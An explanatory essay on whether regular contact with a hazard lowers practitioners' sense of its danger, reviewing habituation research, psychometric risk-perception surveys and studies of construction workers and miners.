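# Does familiarity with a hazard lower practitioners' sense of its danger?

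## What does it mean to say that familiarity lowers perceived risk?

Perceived risk is a person's stated judgement, given as a rating or an estimate, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Psychologists collect these judgements about technologies, illnesses and dangers at work, and compare them between groups. One such group is practitioners, people such as miners, roofers or engineers who build AI systems, whose jobs bring them into regular contact with a hazard. A common claim is that practitioners fear their hazard less than outsiders do because their fear has faded over many uneventful days.

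The claim matters because other people ask practitioners how dangerous a hazard is. Practitioners usually know the hazard best, but they are also the most exposed to any effect repetition has on judgement. A miner may be calm because of what he knows about the rock above him, in which case a visitor has good reason to be calm too. But if repetition has only dulled his fear, he would be just as calm under a roof that was about to fail. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because the same years on the job provide both the knowledge and the repetition.

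"Familiarity" also has two meanings: how much contact a person has had with a hazard, and how well known the hazard is. The idea that fear fades with familiarity refers to contact. A technician may handle a new solvent every day although nobody has studied its long-term effects, while most people know that asbestos is dangerous but have never knowingly touched it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) identifies the two main factors behind people's ratings in risk-perception surveys: dread, which combines fear with catastrophic and uncontrollable harm, and unknown risk, which concerns knowledge rather than contact.

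### Probability, fear and precaution

Studies of risk perception measure at least three different things: the probability people state, the fear they feel, and what they do to protect themselves. A hypothetical roofer with fifteen years in the trade might still quote the correct rate of serious falls, which he remembers from his safety course. But he no longer feels the fear he felt at the edge of a roof in his first month, and he leaves his harness unclipped for short jobs, though he used to clip it every time. A researcher who asked him only for the fall rate would conclude that familiarity had no effect on him. One who asked about fear would record a large drop, and one who watched him work would see him skip a precaution that could save his life.

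Loewenstein and colleagues explain why the measures can differ. Judged risk depends mostly on the probability and severity of the outcomes. Fear depends more on how vividly a person can picture the harm, on personal experience and on past conditioning, and it barely responds to changes in probability. Many people fear a plane crash they know is very unlikely but feel little about the drive to the airport. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feeling and judgement conflict, feeling often drives behaviour.

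Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, measured how closely people's judgments of likelihood match their feelings about a risk. They asked 94 online participants to rate 32 health threats, from nosebleeds to serious heart attacks, for how likely they were to get the condition, how fearful they were of it and how vulnerable to it they felt. Likelihood and fear correlated at only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. The participants also ranked the conditions they would most want to rule out for good. Of the three ratings, fear best predicted that ranking. Once the researchers allowed for the other two ratings, people gave lower priority to conditions they thought more likely. These were members of the public thinking about illness, and the ranking measured what they wanted rather than what they did, so the exact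 figures will not carry over to a building site, but the gap between judged likelihood and fear probably will. The gap also makes older studies harder to interpret, because researchers at first measured risk perception mainly as judged likelihood and severity and only later added worry and gut feeling, as *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception and links with intention* recounts.

To explain the reversed result, Ferrer and colleagues suggest that people who are motivated to protect themselves may rate their own risk as lower. Such ratings may be accurate. Suppose that a harness prevents nine out of ten serious falls. A roofer who always clips on then runs a tenth of the risk of one who never does, and his low rating is a result of his caution. Survey answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded. A careful veteran could give different answers to "How dangerous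 is roofing?", "How likely are you to have a serious fall?" and "How likely would you be to have one without a harness?" without contradicting himself.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a case of knowledge without fear. In a card game that Bechara and co-workers ran in 1997, players drew from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also held occasional losses so large that a player who stuck to them would lose money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reportedly understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the $100 decks soon after each loss and often went bankrupt. Other players showed a jump in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, just before a risky draw, and the patients did not. Brain damage differs from long experience with a hazard, and Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the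 injury may have impaired more than fear. They add that the result depends on how the experimenters set up the decks, since the fearless players would have come out ahead if the risky decks had paid better overall. Losing one's fear is therefore harmful where a rare loss outweighs a steady gain, but may be harmless or even useful elsewhere.

Feelings can also change people's estimates of risk. Johnson and Tversky, whose experiment Loewenstein and colleagues cite, found that people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. If a bad mood raises estimates, fading fear may lower them, and the change in feeling would then change perceived risk in the strict sense. Feelings probably have less effect on a memorized figure, like the roofer's, than on a guess.

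### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The encyclopedia entry *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that turns its head when a bell first rings, then turns it less often and less far as the ringing is repeated. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn its head again the next time the bell rings.

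Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of the characteristics of habituation in *Psychological Review* in 1966. The list has nine points in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a course handout. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, updated the description, and Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, give the ten points of the newer version in short form. Two points are especially useful as signatures:

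- **Spontaneous recovery:** the response returns, at least in part, after a period without the stimulus.
- **Dishabituation:** the response returns after a different and usually strong stimulus, such as the mouse.

A response fades faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and may not visibly fade at all when the stimulus is very intense. Fading also speeds up after several rounds of fading and recovery, so a worker should lose any unease sooner after a tenth holiday than after the first. A dishabituating stimulus loses its effect with repetition, so a monthly accident film should become less effective at restoring workers' respect for heights.

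Tiredness also weakens responses, but *Habituation to pain* quotes a definition of habituation from Rankin and colleagues that excludes any decline caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. Recovery after rest cannot distinguish habituation from tiredness, since muscles also recover with rest. The cat's renewed turning toward the bell after the mouse can, because a cat with exhausted neck muscles would still not turn. Electrical recordings also show that the first relay in the cat's auditory system responds to the bell as strongly as before, so the cat still hears it.

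Habituation is itself a kind of learning, one that reduces the ability of a stimulus to evoke its usual response (Hall and Rodríguez, *Habituation and Conditioning*). It differs from learning about outcomes, in which a person revises an estimate of how often the stimulus leads to harm. A worker can habituate to the sound of a siren and still believe that it means fire. The two are not entirely separate, though. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes a proposal by Hall and Rodríguez that a stimulus loses its salience because nothing follows it. On that view, habituation is close to a crude form of learning that the stimulus is harmless.

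As Lloyd and colleagues note, the list comes mostly from experiments in which a stimulus triggers a reaction. It could reasonably be applied to fear at the edge of a roof, but it is poorly suited to a risk rating on a questionnaire, except where fear affects the rating.

### Four routes from exposure to a lower rating

Regular contact with a hazard can lower a practitioner's sense of danger in at least four ways. A roofer's fear may fade, so that the roof edge no longer alarms him. He may stop noticing the loose tile or the warning tape, and so leave them out of his judgement. He may keep a rough count of how often a day on the roof ends badly and move his estimate of the risk towards that record. He may also gain skill or control, placing his feet better and learning which battens will hold. In that case the danger itself falls, and he is right to rate his own risk lower.

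Comparing novices with veterans cannot distinguish these four routes, since all of them produce calmer veterans. *Habituation*, a paper on measuring the phenomenon, similarly argues that a decline in response over repeated presentations is a weak measure by itself and that researchers need a common test. For practitioners, the most informative tests are events that interrupt their ordinary routine.

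| Route | After a break | After an accident | When the hazard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading emotion | Fear returns in part, then fades faster than before | Fear jumps, then sinks again if nothing more happens | Fear returns if the hazard looks or feels different |
| Fading attention | The worker notices the hazard again for a while | The worker watches for danger for a while | A visible change draws attention and a hidden one does not |
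| Learning from outcomes | The estimate stays where it was | The estimate rises and stays up, though by less after a long safe record | The estimate shifts only if the worker knows of the change |
| Growing skill or control | The rating rises only if skill has rusted | The rating rises if the worker's own error was the cause | The rating rises where old skills do not carry over |

A roofer learns nothing about the danger of roofs during a two-week holiday, so if he feels uneasy on the Monday he returns and fine by Wednesday, habituation is the likelier explanation. Unease after a long absence is harder to interpret, because he may really have become clumsier. A calm return is weaker evidence, since some habituation lasts for weeks and he may still have habituated.

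A colleague's fall from a roof both frightens a worker and gives him evidence of how dangerous the roof is. The dual-process theory of Groves and Thompson, as summarised in a second course handout from Florida State University, treats dishabituation as a temporary rise in arousal on top of habituation that remains intact. On that account, the fear fades and the worker is as habituated as before. A worker who has learned from the accident should still give a higher estimate of the risk months later, so the timing of a follow-up survey matters as much as its questions.

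The laboratory evidence on changes in the hazard is mixed. Dissegna and colleagues review an experiment in which people learned to ignore a distracting flash on a screen showing a particular scene, such as countryside. The next day, they still ignored the flash if the scene was the same, but it distracted them if the scene had changed to, for example, an industrial landscape. In a skin-conductance study by Churchill and co-workers, however, habituation carried over to new surroundings. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a roofer on an unfamiliar site might pay closer attention to his surroundings yet feel no more afraid than before. Neither process would help him detect an anchor bolt that had rusted out of sight.

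Skill is the easiest route to check directly. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) checked it by placing a virtual plank both at ground level and high in the air. On the ground, nearly everyone walked to the end on the first attempt.

### Routine hazards and rare catastrophes

A calmer practitioner may or may not be mistaken about the danger, depending on the hazard. Routine hazards, such as hot pans and slippery floors, cause harm often enough to give practitioners frequent feedback. Most practitioners never experience a rare catastrophic outcome in their careers, but the harm is so large that it accounts for most of the expected loss.

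Suppose a job in a chemical plant carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor injury each day. Over a year of 250 working days, a worker can expect two or three injuries and has about an 8 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 250) of having none, so anyone who thinks the job harmless will soon learn otherwise. Suppose the plant also carries a one in a million chance of an explosion each day. Over a forty-year career of 10,000 working days, the chance of never seeing an explosion is about 99 per cent. In a plant ten times as dangerous it is still about 90 per cent, so a worker in either plant will most likely never see an explosion and could not tell from experience which plant is safer. Yet if an explosion is a million times as bad as a minor injury, explosions account for a hundred times as much expected loss as minor injuries, even in the safer plant.

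This difference affects the four routes unequally. How much fear and attention fade depends on the number and strength of the stimuli that reach the worker, and a storage tank that could level the building may look and sound duller than a table saw. Learning from outcomes works well for the saw, but the tank provides almost no outcomes to learn from. Practice makes an operator better at preventing small spills, and he can check his progress by counting them. For explosions, he has to rely on other people's accident records and on engineering analysis, which he can't get from daily contact with his own plant.

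## What do risk-perception surveys show about familiar hazards?

People who say that familiar hazards seem less dangerous often cite surveys in which members of the public rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. The surveys grew out of a debate about how safe a technology has to be. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer that question from existing statistics, assuming that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so the risks people already ran would show which risks they accepted. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986) summarises his two main conclusions. The first is that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk. The second is that the public tolerates about 1,000 times more risk from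 voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, points out that voluntariness fits some cases badly. For example, a car ferry trip would count as involuntary, although nobody forces the passengers aboard. Another quality of the hazards might explain the difference better, and one way to find it was to ask people directly.

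### How the surveys work

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs published a study that became a model for later risk-perception surveys. Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. The participants were 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, smoking, swimming, surgery, vaccinations and nuclear power.

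In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the same procedure. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item and others only its risks. Those judging risks considered the risk of dying for everyone an activity affects, so the risk of motor vehicles included the risk to pedestrians. They ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and rated every item on nine seven-point scales.

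The 1978 researchers averaged the participants' ratings to get one score per hazard on each scale. Many of the scales were correlated. For example, hazards that people saw as voluntary also tended to be rated as well known and controllable. Factor analysis condenses overlapping scales into a few composite scores, called factors, and a scale's loading shows how closely it follows a factor. Two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the nine scales, the first for 59 per cent and the second for 21 per cent. Later studies called them unknown risk and dread risk.

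The table below gives the 1978 loadings. Its last column gives correlations with perceived risk across the 30 hazards, which Slovic and colleagues calculated from a larger sample of 95 lay people (League members and their spouses, business club members, and students). All figures are absolute values, so they don't show direction.

| Characteristic | Ends of the scale | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk | Correlation with perceived risk |
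|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary / involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Immediacy | immediate / delayed | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely / not known | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Known to science | known precisely / not known | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Control | uncontrollable / controllable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Newness | new / old | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
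| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time / kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Dread | calm / great dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal / certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The surveys cover familiarity through the newness scale and the two knowledge scales, which all belong mainly to the unknown factor. On the newness scale, people rate whether a risk is new and novel or old and familiar, and Slovic and colleagues list this scale as "familiarity". But none of these scales measures how much contact the rater has had with the hazard.

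The dread scale is more relevant to whether fear fades. Its low end describes a risk that people have learned to live with and can think about calmly. A low dread score could therefore partly reflect habituation, although the question is about people in general rather than the rater's own history.

### Dread, newness and perceived risk

Dread predicts perceived risk far better than newness does. Dread has a correlation of 0.68 with perceived risk, so the two share 46 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Newness has a correlation of 0.05 and shares about a quarter of one per cent. The original 1978 correlations were similar, at 0.64 for dread, 0.67 for severity (ignoring the sign) and 0.05 for newness. Hazards that the exposed people knew well scored slightly higher on risk, but the correlation of 0.20 (ignoring the sign) was not statistically significant. The sample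 was also small, at thirty hazards. If they were a random selection, the true correlation for newness could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4, so the study excludes a strong link but not a modest one.

These numbers undercut the common reading of the work, which Sjöberg describes as the claim that people fear a new technology because it is new. The unknown factor seems to support this reading because it covered nearly three times as much variation in the nine scales as the dread factor, but a factor can summarise the scales well without predicting perceived risk. If the participants had also rated each hazard's weight and noise, a "machinery" factor might have emerged whether or not anyone thought heavy, noisy things were dangerous.

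Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 U.S. adults recruited online. The ranking of hazards by perceived risk was similar to that of 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The two factors were also more distinct this time. Dread loaded 0.90 on its own factor and only 0.20 in absolute value on the unknown factor.

The new ratings did not support the familiarity claim either. Participants rated handguns as older and better known to the people exposed than food colouring, yet they gave handguns a mean risk score of 77 and food colouring 17. Smoking, fire fighting, police work and motor vehicles also combined high risk scores with well-known dangers. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used dread and unknown risk together to predict perceived risk, higher dread scores raised it and higher unknown-risk scores lowered it by about the same amount. On average, participants saw the better-known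 hazards as riskier.

Their analysis of all nine scales at once is harder to interpret. With the other scales held constant, a hazard one point newer scored 14.4 points higher on risk, as the familiarity claim would predict. But a hazard one point better known to the people exposed scored 17.3 points higher, the opposite of what the claim would predict. Old hazards are nearly always well known too (the two scales correlated at 0.86 in absolute value), so these effects would mostly cancel, and a hazard one point older and one point better known would score only about 3 points higher. Dread and severity had no significant effect with the other scales held constant, although each correlated strongly with perceived risk when taken alone. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, each separate estimate is too fragile to base much on.

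The best survey evidence for a newness effect comes from a larger set of hazards. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed the mean ratings that 175 people had given to 84 products, technologies and activities. Newer hazards scored higher on both dread and perceived risk. Considered alone, newness had a coefficient of 0.42 in absolute value for what appears to be dread and 0.23 for what appears to be perceived risk. But it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, and it was no longer significant for either measure once Gregory and Mendelsohn added the other characteristics, such as harm to future generations and the benefits of each item.

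Gregory and Mendelsohn found lower risk and dread ratings for items that gave people more pleasure, and somewhat lower ratings for items with greater economic benefits. They conclude that people partly subtract benefits when they rate risk, even when asked only about risk. A miner's low rating of mining might therefore reflect his wages and not only his familiarity with the work.

How well people understand a hazard seems to affect how they interpret an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine accidents that each killed one or two people, and to rate how far each would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents to come. Across 30 hazards, this rating correlated at 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.58 with the dread factor. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but a small release of radiation inside a reactor building might suggest to them that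 engineers do not understand reactors well enough. Poor understanding may therefore make people react more strongly to bad news about a hazard, even if it has little effect on how they rate the hazard when there has been no accident.

### Differences between hazards and changes within a person

The surveys compare different hazards at a single time, using ratings averaged over people, whereas the claim about practitioners is about how one person's sense of one hazard changes over time. Even a strong correlation between newness and perceived risk would therefore not show that anyone's fear fades, and fear could fade without such a correlation.

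In this invented example, workers at two factories rate the same three hazards in their first year and again in their tenth. Each number below is the average for the same group of workers.

| Hazard | How old and familiar (1 to 7) | Factory A, year 1 | Factory A, year 10 | Factory B, year 1 | Factory B, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solvent | 2 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Forklift | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
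| Ladder | 6 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

In factory A, the correlation between a hazard's age and its rating is −1, but ten years of contact have not changed any of the ratings. The workers may just know that the solvent is more dangerous than the ladder. In factory B, a hazard's age makes no difference to its rating, yet every rating has halved. A researcher who visited on a single day would find a familiarity effect in factory A and none in factory B, even though ratings fell only in factory B. The near-zero correlation in the 1978 study is therefore weak evidence against fading fear, just as a strong correlation would have been weak evidence for it.

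Comparing surveys over time comes a little closer to measuring change. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants in 2013 judged 66 per cent of the risks acceptable as they stood, up from 40 per cent in 1978. The researchers suggest that many of the activities had become safer and that people had grown more used to them, but they cannot separate these causes because they surveyed different people, drawn from a more varied population. Perceptions of individual hazards also moved in different directions. Nuclear power fell from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth out of 30, yet it still had the second-highest risk score. Vaccinations rose on both factors despite 35 more years of use.

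Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that a pattern across hazards need not hold across people. They returned to their 95 lay participants and tested, for each hazard separately, whether the people who rated it as more familiar also rated it as less risky. The correlation between familiarity and perceived risk averaged −0.09 over the 30 hazards, and its absolute value never exceeded 0.30. The correlations with perceived risk averaged 0.19 for dread and 0.26 for severity, also much weaker than the correlations across hazards.

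A comparison of this kind is likely to produce low correlations, because careless answers no longer average out and some people use the extremes of a scale more freely than others. If everyone agrees that bicycles are old and familiar, there is also little variation in familiarity to compare with the risk ratings. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Gardner and co-workers that addressed this lack of variation by choosing people likely to disagree. Its 367 respondents, who included environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, rated nuclear power. Many of the links found in comparisons between hazards also appeared among these respondents.

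But comparing different people does not show whether any of them changed over time. Nervous people may avoid a dangerous trade or leave it early, so the most experienced workers could be the calmest even if none of them had become calmer. To measure a change, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they gained experience.

### Sjöberg's criticism and the reply

Sjöberg's main objection to the psychometric model is that averaging ratings across people makes it look much more powerful than it is. The model's two factors seem to explain 60 per cent or more of the variation in perceived risk, but he estimates that they explain only about 20 per cent in individuals' ratings. He calls the error an ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups.

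Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variation that the two factors explain. Suppose a quarter of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between hazards, and the rest from personal differences and careless answers. If the two factors explain 80 per cent of the hazard part, they explain 20 per cent of the variation in single ratings (0.25 × 0.8). Averaging the same ratings over 75 people divides the personal part by 75, from 0.75 to 0.01, and leaves the hazard part at 0.25. The factors then explain 0.20 out of 0.26, or 77 per cent.

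Sjöberg also questions the direction of cause and effect. People may dread nuclear power because they already think it is risky, in which case dread is a poor explanation for perceived risk. The same doubt applies to any survey taken at one time, but it weakens the evidence that dread raises perceived risk more than the evidence that newness has little effect. Sjöberg considers novelty a weak factor. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he adds that the many successful repetitions prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method.

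He also points out that people usually rate a risk as smaller for themselves than for others, especially when they believe they can control it. When it is unclear whose risk a question is about, they seem to answer for people in general. The 1978 question was about deaths among everyone an activity affects, so the answers would not have shown a worker's belief that he personally was safe.

Defenders of the paradigm reply that averaging suits its original question, which was why people treat some technologies differently from others. Slovic and colleagues accepted the loss of individual detail in return for a more stable comparison. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) point out that most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so critics could not tell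 which change had reduced the model's explanatory power. In a survey in Santiago, Chile, Bronfman and colleagues separated the two changes and found that each reduced the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* suggests that the classic model may also explain differences between people when combined with their social and demographic background.

The reply is a convincing defence of the model's original purpose, since averaged ratings do help explain why the public worries more about nuclear power than about power mowers. But those averages are much weaker support for the familiarity claim, which concerns individuals, and the findings from Santiago confirm that the model explains less when researchers compare people.

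The two factors may also be less stable when people rate a single hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed American ratings of covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The two knowledge scales consistently grouped together, as did dread, fatality and catastrophic impact, but control and voluntariness formed a third factor for two of the four hazards.

### What the expert sample adds

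In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared three groups of lay people with a group of experts. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed estimated annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics studied, including how new or well known a hazard was.

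The experts' low rating of nuclear power's risk cannot show whether daily contact with a hazard lowers people's sense of its danger, because the researchers did not compare the experts by their contact with each hazard. As Sjöberg points out, the experts were a very small group of professional risk assessors who judged widely different hazards, and few people can have worked with handguns, food colouring and reactors alike. Surveys of workers about their own jobs come closer to measuring the effect of contact, because the hazard stays roughly the same while the workers' experience differs.

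## Do experienced workers see less danger in their own jobs?

If familiarity with a hazard lowers people's sense of its danger, a builder with twenty years in the trade should rate his work as less dangerous than a newcomer does. Studies comparing new and experienced workers in several industries have found conflicting results. Most of the differences are small, and their direction seems to depend on how researchers measured experience, such as by years in the industry or years at one site, and on whether workers judged their own job or a hazard in a photograph.

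### Construction workers

*Safety Disconnect* (Lafuente, Abad and Vaillant, 2018) found that people with more years of work experience rated their own tasks as less hazardous. It analysed interviews with 558 Spanish construction workers and 215 safety experts from late 2010 and early 2011, in which each person rated their tasks from 1 (not at all dangerous) to 5 (extremely dangerous). The analysis controlled for safety training, workload, interruptions and relations with co-workers. If experience made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

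Lafuente and colleagues found that experienced people saw less danger. Their abstract can be misread as the opposite, because they write that experience has a "significantly negative effect on perceived work safety". But "perceived safety" is their name for the danger scale, on which 5 is the most dangerous answer, so a negative effect means a lower danger rating.

The effect was probably modest. The paper describes experience in years, but its coefficient of −0.21 more likely applies to the logarithm of years, since the researchers used the logarithm for hours of training. If each year had that effect, ten years would move a person by more than a whole answer category, which is hard to reconcile with how little of the variation the model explains. If the coefficient applies to the logarithm, someone with twenty years' experience would differ from someone with one year by about a third of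 an answer category.

Lafuente and colleagues then let the effect of experience differ between workers and experts. Neither the effect for experts nor the difference between the two groups' effects was statistically significant, and they concluded that experience does not explain why the groups' ratings differ. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the estimate for workers alone, the sum of those two terms, is still −0.21. Judging by the published standard errors, that estimate is probably still statistically significant.

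They suggest that repeating a task gives workers a "naïve" sense of safety, but they had no accident records to compare with the ratings and did not control for age or trade. The veterans may have had safer tasks. The safety experts gave a higher average danger rating than the workers (3.61 against 3.40), but they were rating their own tasks, so the difference does not show that the workers underestimated the danger of theirs. Experts with more hours of training gave higher danger ratings, while workers with more training gave lower ones, perhaps because it had taught the workers to protect themselves.

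A study of Italian builders found the opposite. In *Occupational risk perception of construction workers*, Mastrantonio and Cofini (2024) surveyed employees of six companies rebuilding L'Aquila after the 2009 earthquake. Of the 209 who answered a question about whether injuries were a relevant danger in their job, 37 per cent said "at all", the questionnaire's wording for "not at all". These workers averaged 16.5 years' seniority, compared with 21.3 years for those who did see a danger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

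The association between seniority and seeing danger was no longer significant once Mastrantonio and Cofini adjusted for workers' beliefs about what causes injuries. After that adjustment, each extra year of service multiplied the odds of seeing a danger by 1.04 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.09). Over ten years, that compounds to about 1.4 (0.9 to 2.3). The study therefore does not establish that concern rises with seniority, but a large fall would be hard to reconcile with these figures. The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect, since long service may be what teaches builders that, for example, missing guardrails cause injuries.

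The Spanish and Italian workers answered different questions, so their results are less contradictory than they look. An experienced worker could believe both that injuries are a real danger in his job and that his own tasks are only moderately dangerous.

### Miners

In American mines, newcomers to the industry were among those who saw the least danger. Researchers working for or with the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) showed two photographs to 1,232 mineworkers during their compulsory annual safety training (Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues, 2018, *The Effect of Work Experience on Risk Assessment Skills*). One photograph showed a rock-crusher platform with a missing rail, where an accident was unlikely but would be severe. The other showed pipes and cables in front of a workshop entrance, where someone might well trip but would probably not be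 badly hurt. The miners rated the severity, probability and overall risk of an accident on five-point scales.

Miners with up to two years in the industry and those with 21 to 30 years gave significantly lower ratings for overall risk. Severity ratings were highest among miners with 11 to 20 years, and probability ratings did not change significantly with experience. Fading fear might explain the low overall ratings at 21 to 30 years, but miners with more than 30 years did not give similarly low ratings.

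Ratings followed a different pattern when miners were compared by time at one site. Those in their first two years at a site rated accidents as more severe than all the longer-serving groups did, and those with more than 30 years rated accidents as more probable than anyone else did. Overall risk ratings did not differ significantly. Bellanca and colleagues suggest that miners may get used to the hazards around them, which would lower their severity ratings, but also note that senior workers often move to posts further from danger. Habituation alone would not explain the higher probability ratings among the longest-serving miners. The researchers suggest that miners who frequently encounter a hazard come to think an accident more likely.

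Age had a stronger effect than either kind of experience. Older miners generally gave higher ratings for probability and overall risk. The statistical model estimates the effects of age and experience separately, but a miner who stays in the industry gains both, so the estimate for experience alone does not describe how ratings would change over a career.

Bellanca and colleagues also had a rough benchmark, the ratings of 13 mine safety professionals. In a laboratory session, the professionals rated the same hazards at about 3.5 for overall risk, while the miners in training rated them at 2.65 and 2.75. The researchers acknowledge that no objective measure of these risks exists, so the gap could as easily reflect excessive caution among the professionals as complacency among the miners. Students on mining courses in the same laboratory session also gave lower ratings than the professionals,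 so having little contact with these hazards did not produce greater alarm.

Judging a photograph of an unfamiliar mine mostly tests how well someone understands a hazard, and less how safe they feel at work. Bellanca and colleagues describe earlier research in which construction workers underestimated the risk that ladders and scaffolding posed to themselves but rated it higher for a co-worker. Experienced pilots also perceived less risk, apparently because they trusted their ability to deal with it. In another study, however, miners who worked closest to a hazard rated it as more dangerous than others did, including their superintendent. Experience might teach people to take a hazard seriously while also making them more confident that they can avoid it.

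A worker must also notice a hazard before he can rate it. In a related NIOSH experiment, 49 mineworkers, safety professionals and students stood inside a circular projection of scenes from a surface stone mine and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health and Safety* (Haas, Eiter and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with less than a year in their current position found 49 per cent of the hazards. The figure was 65 per cent for those with 11 to 20 years and 56 per cent for those with more than 20. The last group made up only 6 per cent of the sample, or about three people, so its lower score is weak evidence that attention fades with long experience.

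Eiter and Bellanca (2020), in *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training*, compared how many hazards different groups found in the same task. Safety professionals found significantly more than students, but experienced miners, who averaged almost 14 years in the industry, did not. Years of experience alone had not clearly made the miners better or worse at spotting hazards.

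The participants also read about workers taking shortcuts, such as climbing onto a conveyor belt to fetch a dropped wrench without first locking the belt out. People who would feel less comfortable taking such shortcuts found somewhat more hazards (a correlation of 0.28). They may look harder because they are cautious, or be cautious because they see more hazards. Eiter and Bellanca also cite Haas and colleagues' finding that workers new to a site or to mining tend to tolerate less risk and follow safety rules more closely. This finding supports the claim that familiarity makes workers take fewer precautions, even though newcomers to mining gave the photographed hazards low ratings.

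A Chinese survey supports the claim for perceived risk. Zheng, Rao and colleagues (2015), in *The more involved in lead-zinc mining risk the less frightened*, surveyed 220 residents of a mining area in Fenghuang County, rather than a sample of miners. Residents who were more involved in mining saw less risk in it, a pattern that Zheng and colleagues call a "psychological typhoon eye", after the calm at the centre of a storm. But involvement is not the same as length of contact. It may also bring income, which could by itself lower the residents' risk ratings, as benefits seemed to do in the ratings that Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed.

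### Comparing ratings with accident rates

Experienced workers who rate their danger as low are wrong only if they underestimate their own risk, and they often face less risk than newer workers. Haas and colleagues cite research on American mining from 1995 to 2004 in which employees in their first year on the job accounted for 28 per cent of injuries and 31 per cent of deaths. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work first-year employees did. If they worked 30 per cent of the hours, their risk was about the same as everyone else's. Workers also leave many injuries unreported.

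A larger Spanish study, *Risk self-perception and occupational accidents* (García-Mainar and Montuenga, 2024), avoids both problems by using death rates. García-Mainar and Montuenga analysed 13,096 male employees who worked more than 30 hours a week, drawn from a 2007 to 2010 national survey that asked workers to rate the risk in their current job from 0 to 10. They used official accident records to calculate death rates for different combinations of occupation, industry, age, contract type, seniority and year, and gave each man the rate for workers like him.

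| Time in current job | Fatal accidents per 100,000 workers | Average perceived risk (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 18.40 | 4.31 |
| 1 to 5 years | 9.84 | 4.32 |
| 6 to 15 years | 7.58 | 4.32 |
| Over 15 years | 5.53 | 4.04 |

The death rate in the longest-serving group is 70 per cent lower than in the newest, but the average rating is only 6 per cent lower. If either group is too calm for the danger it faces, it is probably the newcomers. The figures can't show whether either group's rating is accurate, because nobody knows how many deaths a rating of 4 should correspond to. The men may also have been thinking of injuries and illnesses when they gave their ratings. Greater skill may not explain the lower death rate among longer-serving men. Many newcomers were probably on fixed-term contracts, and men on those contracts had a death rate of 13.2 per 100,000, compared with 7.4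 for men in permanent jobs.

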